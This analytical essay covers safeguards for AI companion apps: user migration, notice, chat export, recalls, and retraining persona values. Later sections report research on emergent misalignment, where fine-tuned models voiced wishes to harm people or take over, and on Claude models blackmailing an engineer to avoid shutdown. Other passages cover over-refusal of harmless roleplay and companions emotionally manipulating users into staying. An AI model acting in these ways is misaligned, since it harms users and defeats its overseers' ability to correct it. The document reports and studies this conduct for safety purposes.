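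The larger apps also pressure users to stay. The Bureau cites an analysis by De Freitas of 1,200 goodbyes on the six most-downloaded companion apps, including Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. In 37.4% of them, the companion responded with some form of emotional manipulation. A follow-up study found that such tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. A displaced user who tries a rival app for an evening may therefore find it hard to leave.

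### When migration outweighs the benefit

A simple model shows how many users can move to other services before a safeguard does more harm than good. Let h₀ be the average harm per user before the change. Afterwards, a share q of users quit companions altogether and are assumed for now to suffer no harm. A share m move to other services, where the average harm is h₂. The rest, 1 − q − m, stay and suffer an average harm of h₁, which should be lower than h₀ if the safeguard works.

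Average harm after the change is then m·h₂ + (1 − q − m)·h₁. The change helps existing users only if this is less than h₀. Provided that the other services are more harmful than the changed one, rearranging gives:

m < (h₀ − (1 − q)h₁) / (h₂ − h₁)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose h₀ is 1, the safeguard cuts harm to 0.4 for users who stay, harm doubles to 2 for those who move, and 30% quit. The limit is then (1 − 0.7 × 0.4) / (2 − 0.4), or 45%. If fewer than 45% of users move, the change reduces total harm. If more move, total harm rises, even though everyone who stayed or quit is better off.

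The limit depends heavily on the assumptions, as the following equally invented variations show.

| Assumption changed | Largest share who can move before total harm rises |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Other services are four times as harmful as the old one, not twice | 20% |
| The safeguard barely helps those who stay (h₁ = 0.9) | 34% |
| Those who quit suffer some harm too (0.5 each) | 36% |

A weak safeguard can therefore be worse than none if it annoys enough people into leaving, because it does little for the users who stay. But if the other services are only slightly worse than the old one, migration hardly matters. With the original numbers and h₂ below about 1.43, the change reduces harm even if every user who doesn't quit moves to another service.

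Real values are hard to estimate. The benchmark by Wei and colleagues might suggest an h₂ of no more than about 2 for someone moving from Character.AI to another large platform, and below 1 for someone moving to a typical general assistant. But harm depends on more than the rate of unsafe answers. A person who talks for three hours a day on the new site instead of one will get more unsafe answers even if the rate is the same. Qian and colleagues found that people returned to romantic and sexual sites only about three times a month, compared with 16 times for mixed-use companions, so some of the least restrained sites may also hold people's attention least.

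Averages can also hide harm to the most attached users. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 90 are casual and suffer a harm of 0.5 each, while ten are deeply attached and suffer 5.5 each, for a total of 100. A ban makes all the casual users quit, but the ten attached users move to a site that is twice as harmful for them. Total harm rises to 110, even though 90% of users are now free of harm. The formula still works in this case, but only if h₂ is set to 11, the harm to each user who moved. A researcher who assumed that these were average users would underestimate the harm.

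This worry is realistic because casual users have less reason to look for a replacement. The Soulmate users who rebuilt their companions were by definition attached to them.

The formula also leaves out people who have not started using these products. A child who turns 13 after the ban may never form the attachment that an older sibling did, and over several years such children could outnumber the people who were users when the rules changed. Including them would greatly strengthen the case for a safeguard that looked harmful at first, though less so if they start on a small, unrestricted site instead.

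Quitting can also do harm. Users may grieve, and Ambrose objects that blanket bans cut children off from beneficial tools. The third variation in the table counts such losses as 0.5, but someone who relied on the companion for vital support could suffer far more than that.

### Whether the demand just moves elsewhere

López G told the Bureau that banning sites one by one would achieve little: "You don't eliminate demand." On this view, a safeguard at one company mainly changes which company's product a user talks to. If that were entirely true, q would be close to zero, and there would be little reason to adopt an unpopular safeguard unless every service did.

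Evidence from other online restrictions suggests that users do not always take the restricted behaviour elsewhere. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) examined two of the abusive forums that Reddit banned in 2015. More of the forums' members than expected stopped using Reddit altogether. Those who remained cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, so they had not just moved it to other parts of the site.

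In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021) studied two communities that set up their own websites after later Reddit bans. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after moving. But members of one of them, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation on the new site, so, as in the example of the 100 users, a smaller group ended up in a worse place.

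Laws that require pornography sites to check ages had more mixed results. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang and colleagues, 2025) compared US states that passed such laws with similar states without them. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by about half. Searches for its largest rival that did not comply rose by about half, and searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by about a quarter. The similar percentages for the two sites don't mean equal numbers of searches, because the sites started from different levels, and searches don't directly measure visits. Even so, much of the demand evidently went to sites that ignored the law.

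Moving to another companion product is probably easier than the studies of banned Reddit forums suggest, but harder than switching pornography sites. A forum is of little use without its other members, whereas a companion requires only one user and a model. But the user has to rebuild the character and their shared history, and the result may not feel like the same person. Attached users therefore have the strongest reason to move, but they also risk losing the most.

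The best reply to López G is that people can still want something but do less of it when it becomes more trouble. Finding a new site, describing a character again, paying a subscription or proving one's age will each put some people off. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs the roleplay app AICHIKI from Romania, told the Bureau that stronger age checks would only drive users away. Fancsiki meant this as an argument against the checks, but a teenager who leaves one app because of them doesn't necessarily open another.

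Friction works less well when users can easily switch to a looser service, so its effect depends heavily on whether the rules cover small sites too. In Britain they often don't. Qian and colleagues point out that the Online Safety Act does not cover a significant number of AI companions, and they recommend extending it to all of them. Ofcom, which enforces the act, is investigating one larger companion service over its age checks. Small sites are harder to police because someone like Campo can build a new one in three weeks, but they depend on Reddit, Discord and TikTok to find users. If those platforms removed advertisements aimed at teenagers who had just lost a companion, fewer of those teenagers would find the sites.

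## Notice, restoration and other ways to soften a change

A company introducing a safeguard can warn users, phase the change in, let them save their chats, keep the old version running for a while or refund them. Few companies do much of this. In Do and colleagues' catalogue, companies gave no adequate warning of any of the five limits on what users could say.

When companies changed a product without offering practical help, the extra loneliness on users' forums shrank by nearly 4% a day, a rate that would erase it in about ten days. But the researchers recorded only whether a company offered help with each change, counting a refund, a chat export and a helpline number the same way. Their results can't show which remedy works, and there is little evidence for each one separately.

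### Advance notice

Notice gives users time to finish a story, save what they want to keep and get used to the coming change. It is useful only if it specifies what will change, for whom and when.

In *No Time to Say Goodbye*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which 26 people each talked to an AI companion that then disappeared, either suddenly or after a warning. People who got the warning felt less loss, and the difference was largest for sadness. The warning accounted for about a quarter of the variation in loss that remained after statistical adjustment. It lowered loss by 1.55 standard deviations among people who had formed a strong one-sided bond with the companion, and by 0.81 among the others.

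These are large effects, but dividing 26 people by warning and attachment leaves only six or seven in each group, so the true effects could be much smaller. A bond formed during an experiment is also a poor substitute for one that has lasted a year. The researchers found no commercial drawback to giving notice, but a sample this small would miss all but a very large one. Outside the laboratory, users of the companion app Soulmate had about a week's notice of its shutdown, and many still compared the loss to a death.

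Giving notice lets the harmful behaviour continue until the change takes effect. Some users may also use the delay to get around the change, for example by opening a second account with an adult birth date before an age limit begins.

### Gradual limits

People often have some preparation for losing someone, such as an illness, a move to another city or less frequent contact. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) points out that the shutdown of a companion usually comes without such preparation and happens to every user at once. A limit that tightens in steps, like the one Character.AI imposed on minors before its ban, gives users some of that preparation.

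Tapering also leaves some exposure. If a teenager chats for two hours a day and the daily limit falls evenly from two hours to zero over four weeks, the teenager still chats for about 28 hours. A ban announced four weeks ahead would allow 56 hours, and an immediate ban would allow none. Tapering is therefore best suited to harms that build up with use, such as dependence. It is a bad choice for a persona that encourages self-harm, because a single conversation could be enough to cause harm. No study appears to have compared a tapered limit with a sudden one in a companion product.

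### A farewell, and what happened to Moxie

A farewell makes it clear to the user that the relationship is ending. When the makers of Jibo, a home robot, turned off its servers, they had it perform a last dance and give a short speech. "I want to say I've really enjoyed our time together," it said, according to *Does Siri Have a Soul?* (2020).

A scripted goodbye like Jibo's is safer than one the model improvises. People take goodbyes seriously. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that 11% to 20% of users say goodbye when they leave a chat, and that on some apps more than half do after a long conversation. Companions often respond by pleading or trying to make the user feel guilty, and a final conversation in which the persona begged the user not to leave would be worse than none. A farewell also makes little sense when the companion is staying but will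 behave differently.

The shutdown of Moxie, a robot for children aged five to ten, was unplanned. Its maker, Embodied, ran out of money and announced that it would switch off the servers the robot needed. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes parents demanding refunds for the $799 robot and videos of crying children saying goodbye to it.

*Rip Moxie* (Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues, 2026) analysed Embodied's public communications and users' online reactions to the shutdown. The researchers argue that companies carefully design a robot's first meeting with a family but give far less attention to the last one. Because Embodied provided no structured ending, parents had to comfort their children, explain what was happening and sort out the technology themselves. The researchers did not interview families, so the study identifies burdens that people described in public but does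 not show how common they were or how the children were doing months later.

Embodied offered OpenMoxie, which was meant to keep the robot's basic functions working without the company's servers. But according to Aaron's *What Happens When Robots Die?*, owners had to install an update before the servers closed on 30 January 2025, then rely on a volunteer community for support. Some families probably missed the deadline. Those who met it kept a working robot, but the company was no longer there to fix any safety problems discovered later.

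People also disagree about whether a companion like this should be kept going. *I don't Want You to Die* (2025) asked 72 people in the United States about continuing Moxie's service. Support and opposition were nearly equal, and many were unsure. Supporters mostly held the company, its developers and the government responsible, and one suggested that customers could pay $10 a month to keep the robots running.

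### Export of chats and memory

An export gives users a copy of their conversations, and sometimes of the persona's description and stored memories. For example, when the AI company Inflection shifted its focus to business customers, it let users of its chatbot Pi export their chat history.

The same file makes it easier to rebuild the companion on a service with weaker safeguards. A company could reduce this risk by exporting a readable transcript without the persona's instructions, but a determined user can write new instructions from it. Refusing all exports to prevent this would be harsh, since users who only wanted a keepsake would get nothing.

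Exporting chat history also creates a privacy risk, because a user could easily leave a file containing a year of confessions on a shared computer. There is also a risk if the company keeps its own copy in case users come back. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) warns that holding such data indefinitely increases exposure and preserves outdated assumptions about the person. The company can limit that risk by offering the export for a fixed period and then deleting its copy.

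### Refunds and human help

A refund addresses the financial part of the complaint, which was a large part in Replika's case. It doesn't reduce safety, and it makes a company pay for withdrawing something it has sold. But a company that closes because it has run out of money, as Embodied did, may be unable to pay refunds.

Referring users to human help also costs a company little and is safe, provided that the company doesn't imply that anyone upset by the change must be ill. A useful referral would name a helpline, a counsellor or a group of people going through the same loss. However, some people turned to a companion because they found other people hard to reach, and a list of phone numbers doesn't change that. It is unknown whether referrals after a companion changes lead anyone to seek help.

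### Whether users think the change is final

Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied how people make sense of losing a companion. They gathered 307,717 usable posts from five Reddit forums and used a language model to pick out those that seemed to discuss the end or disruption of a relationship with an AI. They then closely read about 800 posts, stopping when further reading produced no new themes.

Users who thought a change could be undone often kept trying to undo it. They moved chat histories to other services, looked for ways around filters and asked others for fixes. One user kept feeding archived conversations into new chats, knowing that the companion would soon "glitch, and die again". A chat export can therefore prolong grief as well as ease it. Users who thought the loss was final were more likely to look back on the relationship and accept that it was over. Those who had ended the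 relationship themselves showed the most closure, even when the decision hurt.

That doesn't prove that certainty or choice causes closure. People who choose to leave may already have been more ready to, and a forum post shows only one moment in a process that may last months. Still, a company can easily say plainly whether the old version will return, and let users pick their own last day within a notice period.

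Poonsiriwong and colleagues go further, proposing companions with an ending built in from the start. In their mock-ups the companion is a cloud, chosen because clouds form and disperse. It congratulates the user on contacting a friend, suggests that their time together is complete and reviews what the user has learned. Nobody has yet tested the mock-ups on users, and the researchers acknowledge that some people have no human relationships to move on to. The researchers also recommend running old and new models side by side during a transition.

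### Restoring the old version

Users ask most directly to have the old companion back, either for a fixed period or through a permanent option to revert. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, an option to revert reduced the expected mourning but did not remove it. They conclude that avoiding changes that disrupt a companion's identity would work better still. This relief doesn't necessarily conflict with the endless repairs on Reddit, since having a working way to revert is different from hoping the company might relent.

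A company that restores the old persona may also restore the behaviour it was trying to stop. Whether that is acceptable depends mainly on who it harms.

Restoring a behaviour is defensible when the users are adults and the behaviour mainly harms minors. Sexual roleplay is the clearest case. An adult who wants it back isn't asking for anything dangerous, and the company can protect children by checking ages. Luka instead restored it to users based on when they had signed up, which didn't establish that they were adults.

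Restoring the old persona isn't defensible if it encouraged self-harm. Adults can die from self-harm too, and a user who agreed to the risk while feeling well would still be talking to the same persona when they felt worse.

Excessive flattery and emotional reliance are harder cases, because the adults who want the old version back may be the ones it harms. Suppose, for illustration, that a product has a million users and 10,000 of them are dangerously dependent on it. If 20,000 users choose to revert, including half of the dependent ones, the company could truthfully report that 98% of its users have the safer version. But 5,000 of the 10,000 people the change was meant to protect would be back on the old one. Some such pattern is likely, because attached users have the most reason to revert.

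A company can sometimes restore part of the old version, such as its name, memories and manner, while keeping a filter or safety routing for conversations about suicide. OpenAI did roughly this in autumn 2025, when it combined the return of GPT-4o with safety routing. This is a reasonable compromise if the dangerous behaviour occurs only at recognisable moments, but it works less well if the danger comes from the warmth present in every message. Before offering any restored version, a company should put it through the same long test conversations as its replacement. A version that fails badly is unsafe to offer, even with a set removal date.

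### When notice would delay protection

If a persona's behaviour contributes to two serious injuries a month, giving 30 days' notice before changing it will allow about two more. The benefit of notice measured so far, a reduced sense of loss among a few people in an experiment, is far too small to justify that. OpenAI was right to withdraw its flattering update to GPT-4o within days, without giving users time to prepare.

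Most of the other remedies don't require a delay. A company can block the dangerous behaviour immediately, explain why the same day, and then offer exports, refunds and human help. It can also limit the immediate change to the dangerous behaviour. If a character encourages suicide and is also very flirtatious, the company can stop the encouragement of suicide at once and give notice before it changes the flirting.

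Companies can give users a general warning much earlier. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests that a company could plan for a companion's end from the start and make sure users understand that it may end. A notice at sign-up could add that the company will change dangerous behaviour immediately. This wouldn't prepare users for a particular date, but it would be more honest than marketing a companion as permanent.

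Companies could avoid giving notice by calling every change urgent. Requiring them to publish evidence of the danger soon after an unannounced change would make this harder without delaying their response to real emergencies.

### Treating companions like products subject to recall

In *From bans to recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, Bernstein (2026) proposes regulating companions more like medicines and cars. Before launch, a company would have to show that a new companion had adequate guardrails, did not foster excessive use and did not displace human relationships. A regulator could order the recall of a companion already in use, and the company would then have to withdraw it, fix it and show that it was safe before bringing it back.

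Carmakers already carry out some recalls by sending a software update, and Bernstein argues that this method suits chatbots well. Most recalls would probably be voluntary, as they are for cars and medical devices, because companies know that the regulator can order a recall if they don't act. Companies would also have to report harmful effects. Bernstein leaves open whether an existing agency or a new one should hold these powers.

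On this view, a law that bars minors from companions is a recall for one age group, and it ends when a company has a safe version to offer. Bernstein compares this with American drug approval, in which more than a third of applications first get a letter listing deficiencies, and most companies that resubmit eventually win approval. Recalls could also cover products for adults, for example if a companion encouraged suicide. To stop companies from avoiding the rules by moving abroad, app stores could remove their apps and payment firms could refuse to serve them.

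The proposal has two advantages for retrofits. It would apply to every company, so a careful one would no longer lose users to a careless rival. It would also take effect sooner. Bernstein cites the distress of Replika users as a reason not to wait, because each month of delay lets more people form attachments that a later change will disrupt.

Ambrose prefers parental controls because families differ in what their children need. Bernstein answers that minors routinely get around such controls and that companies have little incentive to enforce them.

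The comparison with car recalls is weakest for people who are already attached to a companion. Drivers have no attachment to a faulty brake, but Bernstein would let regulators require companies to remove flattery and human-like presentation, which may be much of what a user loves about a companion. An update that needs no action from users also gives them no say, and Luka removed erotic roleplay this way. Proving that a companion does not impair children's social development could take years of research, so for a 13-year-old the recall might well last until adulthood. These problems don't rule out recalls, but an order should come with an export of users' chats and the kind of help that buyers of other recalled goods expect, such as a refund.

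### Redesigning a ban on romantic roleplay

Suppose a company plans to ban romantic roleplay for all its users, without warning or practical help, because children have been using it. The company could instead ban it only for minors, give 30 days' notice and let users export their chats. The table shows how both plans score on the four risk factors from Do and colleagues, where a higher score means more risk.

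| Risk factor | Unannounced ban for everyone | Ban for minors with notice and export |
|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity | High | High |
| Population vulnerability | Low | High |
| Communication deficit | High | Low |
| Transition-support deficit | High | Low |

The first column matches the researchers' scores for Replika's removal of erotic roleplay (ERP). In the second column, notice and export lower two of the scores. The relational discontinuity score stays high because the affected teenagers still lose a way of relating to their companion.

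The population vulnerability score rises because the change now applies specifically to minors, whereas a ban for everyone counts as affecting the general public. The original ban would have affected the same teenagers, so a company that simply added up its high scores would mistake the rise for a new harm. The rise is better read as a reminder to write the notice for teenagers and have support ready for them.

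By the researchers' estimates, the redesign's practical help would lower the odds that a post expresses loneliness by about a third compared with the original plan. Relational discontinuity was the only factor with a reliable effect on suicidal expression, and the redesign leaves its score unchanged. The company therefore has no reason to expect less suicidal expression among the teenagers who lose the feature, and should watch for it.

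The greatest benefit of the redesign is that far fewer users would lose the feature, which the table doesn't show because its scores don't reflect how many people are affected. Suppose 300,000 users engage in romantic roleplay, 30,000 of them minors, and the age check catches 90% of minors but wrongly flags 3% of adults. The redesign would take the feature from 27,000 minors and 8,100 adults instead of all 300,000 users, so about 88% would keep it. Notice would also help some of the wrongly flagged adults by giving them time to prove their age before the deadline.

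But 3,000 minors would also keep access to romantic roleplay, which a total ban would have prevented. The notice period would also give the other 27,000 another month of it. The company should therefore immediately block sexual content on every account it believes belongs to a minor, and use the 30 days only for milder romance. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends largely on how much the age check can improve.

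## Changing a deployed model's values by further training

Most of the changes described so far don't alter the model's tendencies. A company can also train the existing model further so that it stops producing harmful replies. Users then see no scripted refusals and no change of voice halfway through a conversation. But the company can train on only a limited set of examples, and the model may generalize from them more broadly or more narrowly than intended. Correcting how a persona handles flirting could make it colder in general, or work only in conversations that resemble the examples.

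Researchers have measured both outcomes, almost entirely in models they trained for the purpose and not in companion products.

### How a few examples can change a whole persona

In further training, software adjusts the model's weights slightly, thousands of times, to make the desired replies to example messages more likely. The examples show what the model should write but not why. Suppose a company trains a companion on examples in which it answers sexual advances with "I can't discuss that." The model could learn one new rule about sex. It could also become more like a formal customer service assistant, a type of character it learned from its original training text, because such an assistant would give the same reply.

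A simple calculation shows how quickly the second kind of learning could take over. It treats the model as a mixture of two characters, 95% warm companion and 5% formal assistant. The companion would reply "I can't discuss that" to a sexual advance 10% of the time, and the assistant 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each training example with that reply multiplies the odds in favour of the assistant by nine. The assistant's share rises from 5% to 32% after one example, 81% after two and 97% after three. By then the model reliably refuses sexual advances, but it also says good morning in the assistant's formal tone.

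These numbers are invented, and real training changes the characters as well as the balance between them. But the calculation shows why the wording of the examples matters. If the examples were instead affectionate refusals, which the companion would write 10% of the time and the assistant only 1%, each example would multiply the odds in favour of the companion by ten.

The opposite failure is that training changes the model's behaviour only in situations like the training examples. A model trained on refusals in short chats with strangers may behave as before when a user is eleven months into a romantic roleplay.

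### Bad code and a bad character

Betley and colleagues (2025) found the best-known case of narrow training that changed a model's behavior in unrelated areas. They found it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including answers that expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not produce it.

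How often it happened depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 20% on eight questions the original researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, but only 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it from code to advice. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in one subject at a time, such as health, law, personal finance or car maintenance. In every case, the misbehaviour spread beyond the training subject. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurd advice, so someone who only skims the training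 data could miss the more harmful examples.

The researchers then looked for a cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, in this case about 2.1 million. They compared the features' activity before and after the bad training and tested those that had grown most. The feature with the strongest control over the misbehaviour was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in an ordinary GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the models trained on bad data reduced them. On this account, the model could already write as a villain. Doing so helped it predict bad code, so training on bad code made it more likely to write as a villain and show a villain's other habits.

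*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives this account some support. It found that internal patterns for traits such as "evil" form early in a model's original training and can still be used to control the finished model. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as contested. Some researchers instead think the model infers a bad intention from the examples, and others think the spread comes from the training process itself.

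The effect is also far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 openly available models on insecure code, running each test twice, and evaluated more than a million responses. Only two models became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion weights. One was DeepSeek-V3.1. Asked to complete a sentence about what it would do after a betrayal, the version trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code wrote "track them down and confront them with a gun". *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment in all four model families it tested. Its two open models also had more than 200 billion weights, so both studies are consistent with larger models being more susceptible.

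For companion products, this means such a spread is more likely in the expensive models of large companies. Small services have a different problem, because some small character sites let users connect models without safety training. Wang and colleagues also examined an internal version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and found that it sometimes suggested suicide to a vulnerable user who had not raised it. Further training on harmless text written by people made this worse. Anyone who tunes a model without safety training to sound more human could therefore strengthen the same fault without ever having noticed it.

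#### Stopping early and repairing the damage

Emergent misalignment is often easy to prevent once someone looks for it. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that it usually learned the task before it became misaligned. Stopping at the last safe copy kept an average of 93% of what the model had learned about the task. Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment in GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, even though the bad training had been about code. Good behaviour can therefore also spread from narrow examples, as a company retraining a companion hopes it will.

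In training sets that mixed good and bad examples, misbehaviour appeared once about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature gave an earlier warning, becoming more active when only 5% of the examples were bad and ordinary tests still showed no misbehaviour.

Further training may not repair a model as fully as it appears to. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested common remedies and found that misbehaviour could return in certain contexts, such as when the prompt looked like code. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appeared to hide dangerous knowledge rather than remove it. A company that checks a repaired companion model with ordinary questions could easily miss a fault that returns only in a particular kind of story.

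### Tracking a change with persona vectors

A company would ideally measure how far a persona has moved before users notice. Chen and colleagues (2025) developed persona vectors for this purpose. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. Software prompts the model to show the trait and then to show its opposite, and records the model's internal activity each time. The persona vector v is the difference between the two averages:

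v = mean activity with the trait − mean activity without it

If a model's internal activity a in an ordinary conversation has moved in the direction of a trait's vector v after training, the model has probably gained some of that trait. Software can suppress the trait by replacing a with a + c·v, where c is negative. A company about to retrain a companion could calculate vectors for warmth, flattery and initiative, and check whether a change meant for one has also moved the others. No published test seems to have done this with a companion product.

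Subtracting a vector while the model is writing can make its replies less coherent. Chen and a colleague therefore recommended preventative steering, in which the company adds the vector for a trait such as flattery during training. Because the vector already supplies the flattery in the training data, the weights don't have to change to produce it. When the company removes the vector after training, most of the flattery should disappear.

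Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether this kind of steering affects more than the trait it targets. They trained three small open models on data full of flattery or made-up facts, with different amounts of steering, and measured how often each model then answered harmful requests. Steering against made-up facts affected refusals much more than it affected how often the models made things up. With the strongest steering, Qwen2.5-7B answered 4% of the harmful requests in one safety test, compared with 72% without steering. All three models still made things up at least 70% of the time on the researchers' measure.

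That side effect happened to be welcome, but the results for flattery were smaller and less consistent. The share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered rose from 8.2% to 11.9% in one test and fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% in another. Qwen2.5-14B's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% in one test and did not change in another. Scores for general knowledge and coherence barely changed throughout, so a company that checked only those scores and flattery would have concluded that nothing else had changed.

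Each result comes from a single training run. Training on made-up facts had itself weakened the models' refusals, so the steering may mostly have reversed that effect. Even so, the study gives a good reason to run more than one test on suicide and self-harm before releasing a less flattering companion.

### Training that worked only on the test

The most detailed evidence on training that fails to generalize comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In fictional workplace scenarios, the company's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged a rival's work. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on several kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios.

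| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with replies that also give ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

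Surprisingly, the training in the second row, about 10,000 examples of the right action, removed less than a third of the misbehaviour, even though the situations closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons for the action removed most of the misbehaviour. This fits the calculation about the two characters, since many characters might decline to blackmail someone in a given scene, but fewer would explain that it is wrong to use a person's secrets against them.

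The model in the last row appears to have learned something more general. In its training conversations, a person has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so the examples look quite different from the test. This model also did best on a separate audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour. Training directly on scenarios similar to the test improved the test score but not the audit results, so the company loses its best sign of a problem it still has.

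Anthropic also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why, and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on both cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later training with rewards. Kutasov and colleagues report that the company has used its new methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so this work has reached a real product, though not a companion product.

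Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers think the model partly left the character that had received the safety training and reverted to behaving like AIs in science fiction. This matters for companions because every companion persona has another name, along with its own history and manner. If the same thing happens with these personas, values that a company has trained into its default assistant will be weaker in the characters people are most attached to. A company should therefore test a correction with its most popular characters and include them in the training.

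#### Conflicting results from the same kind of training

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI tried similar document training. Documents about badly behaved AIs made a model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. Documents about well-behaved AIs made no substantial difference in realistic chats and agent tasks. OpenAI's documents, models and later training all differed from Anthropic's, so either company's result could be the exception.

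Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, meaning training in good values, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update explains a research team's plans and gives no failure rate. But Anthropic has had a lot of practice at character training, so a small companion service should expect to do no better.

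How often a character appears in the training text can help explain why only some trained changes spread to new situations. Bad code and bad advice fit a villain, a character that appears thousands of times in every large model's training text. A warm companion who flirts with adults but never with teenagers, and who firmly sends a suicidal user to a doctor, is much rarer. A company that wants this combination has to build it, and a model can fit the examples more easily by becoming cautious in general or by changing only in the situations the examples cover.

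### Refusing harmless requests

Refusing harmless requests out of general caution is called over-refusal. It resembles a filter's false positive, but the refusal comes from the model's own training. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3, an open model, was asked how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. It declined because killing "in any form is illegal and unethical", then offered tips on aiming. When the researchers added an instruction to the prompt, the model acknowledged that the killing was fictional but still refused. Changing how the software selects each word of the reply did work, and it required no retraining.

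Almost any roleplay adventure includes harmless requests that sound harmful, such as a murder in a detective story or a frightened character in a horror story. Filters and retrained models can both refuse these by mistake, but users can blame a filter on the company. After retraining, the character itself refuses, so users who feel that it has become a different persona may well be right.

The form of the training examples may contribute to false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) studied how the structure of safety examples affects them, separating the refusal itself ("I'm sorry, but I cannot assist you with that request") from the explanation after it. A stock opening fits any subject, so a model can easily learn it without learning much about danger, whereas an explanation has to mention what is wrong with the particular request. Kutasov and colleagues' results with ethical reasons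 are consistent with this, although they measured blackmail, not over-refusal.

Counting refusals will probably underestimate the damage to a companion. *Persistent Personas?* (2025), which examined models playing characters in long dialogues, counted a reply as a refusal only if it explicitly declined to answer. A joking or rambling reply in the character's voice counted as an answer. That rule makes sense for a study of explicit refusals, but it would count no refusals from a vampire character who changes the subject whenever anyone mentions blood. After Character.AI introduced PipSqueak 2, users complained of a similar problem, that its characters narrated without taking much part in the scene.

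Safety tests can also miss over-refusal. Tang and colleagues measured replies only to dangerous prompts, so the large fall in harmful answers could partly reflect models that had begun to refuse everything. A companion company could check for this by running a few hundred harmless scenes through the old and new models, then asking readers who don't know which model wrote each reply whether the character refused, dodged or played along. The company would need users' permission to use scenes from real chats.

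### Whether companies should settle values before release

Retraining can change a persona in unintended ways, so it seems sensible to get its values right before anyone is attached to it. Correcting them later is becoming technically easier. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude looked for training methods to fix ten kinds of fault, such as privacy violations, and improved the benchmark scores for all ten without making the models less capable. This progress strengthens the argument for getting values right early, because it leaves the harm to users as the main drawback of a later correction. Such methods don't reduce what a user loses when a companion of two years changes its manner.

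Whether a correction does more good than harm depends on how attached each user is, not on how many users there are. Doubling the number of users doubles both the loss a correction causes and the harm it prevents. Suppose a flattering persona does each user one unit of harm per month, retraining would halve this, and users stay for another year on average. The correction then prevents six units of harm per person. Someone who has had the companion for a month might lose the equivalent of two units when it changes, so the correction benefits them overall. Someone who has had it for three years might lose eight, so it does them more harm than good. These numbers are invented, but as long as attachment deepens with time, delaying a correction increases the loss to existing users without increasing the benefit.

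The argument's weakness is that companies often don't know beforehand which values are wrong. Anthropic's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats. That was enough while people mainly chatted with Claude, and the gap became visible only when models began to use software tools. OpenAI didn't know that its internal model would suggest suicide until it ran tests for another purpose. Lindsey's assessment also implies that a company could get a persona's values exactly right in the conversations it tested and still find that they don't hold in others.

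Values also change when a company replaces its models. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 300,000 real conversations and found that the values Claude expresses differ between models, for example in how far it leans towards emotional warmth or towards rigour. The study is a useful exception among laboratory results because it covers ordinary users of a deployed product. A companion company would need to repeat the measurement for every new model, even if it did not intend to change the persona.

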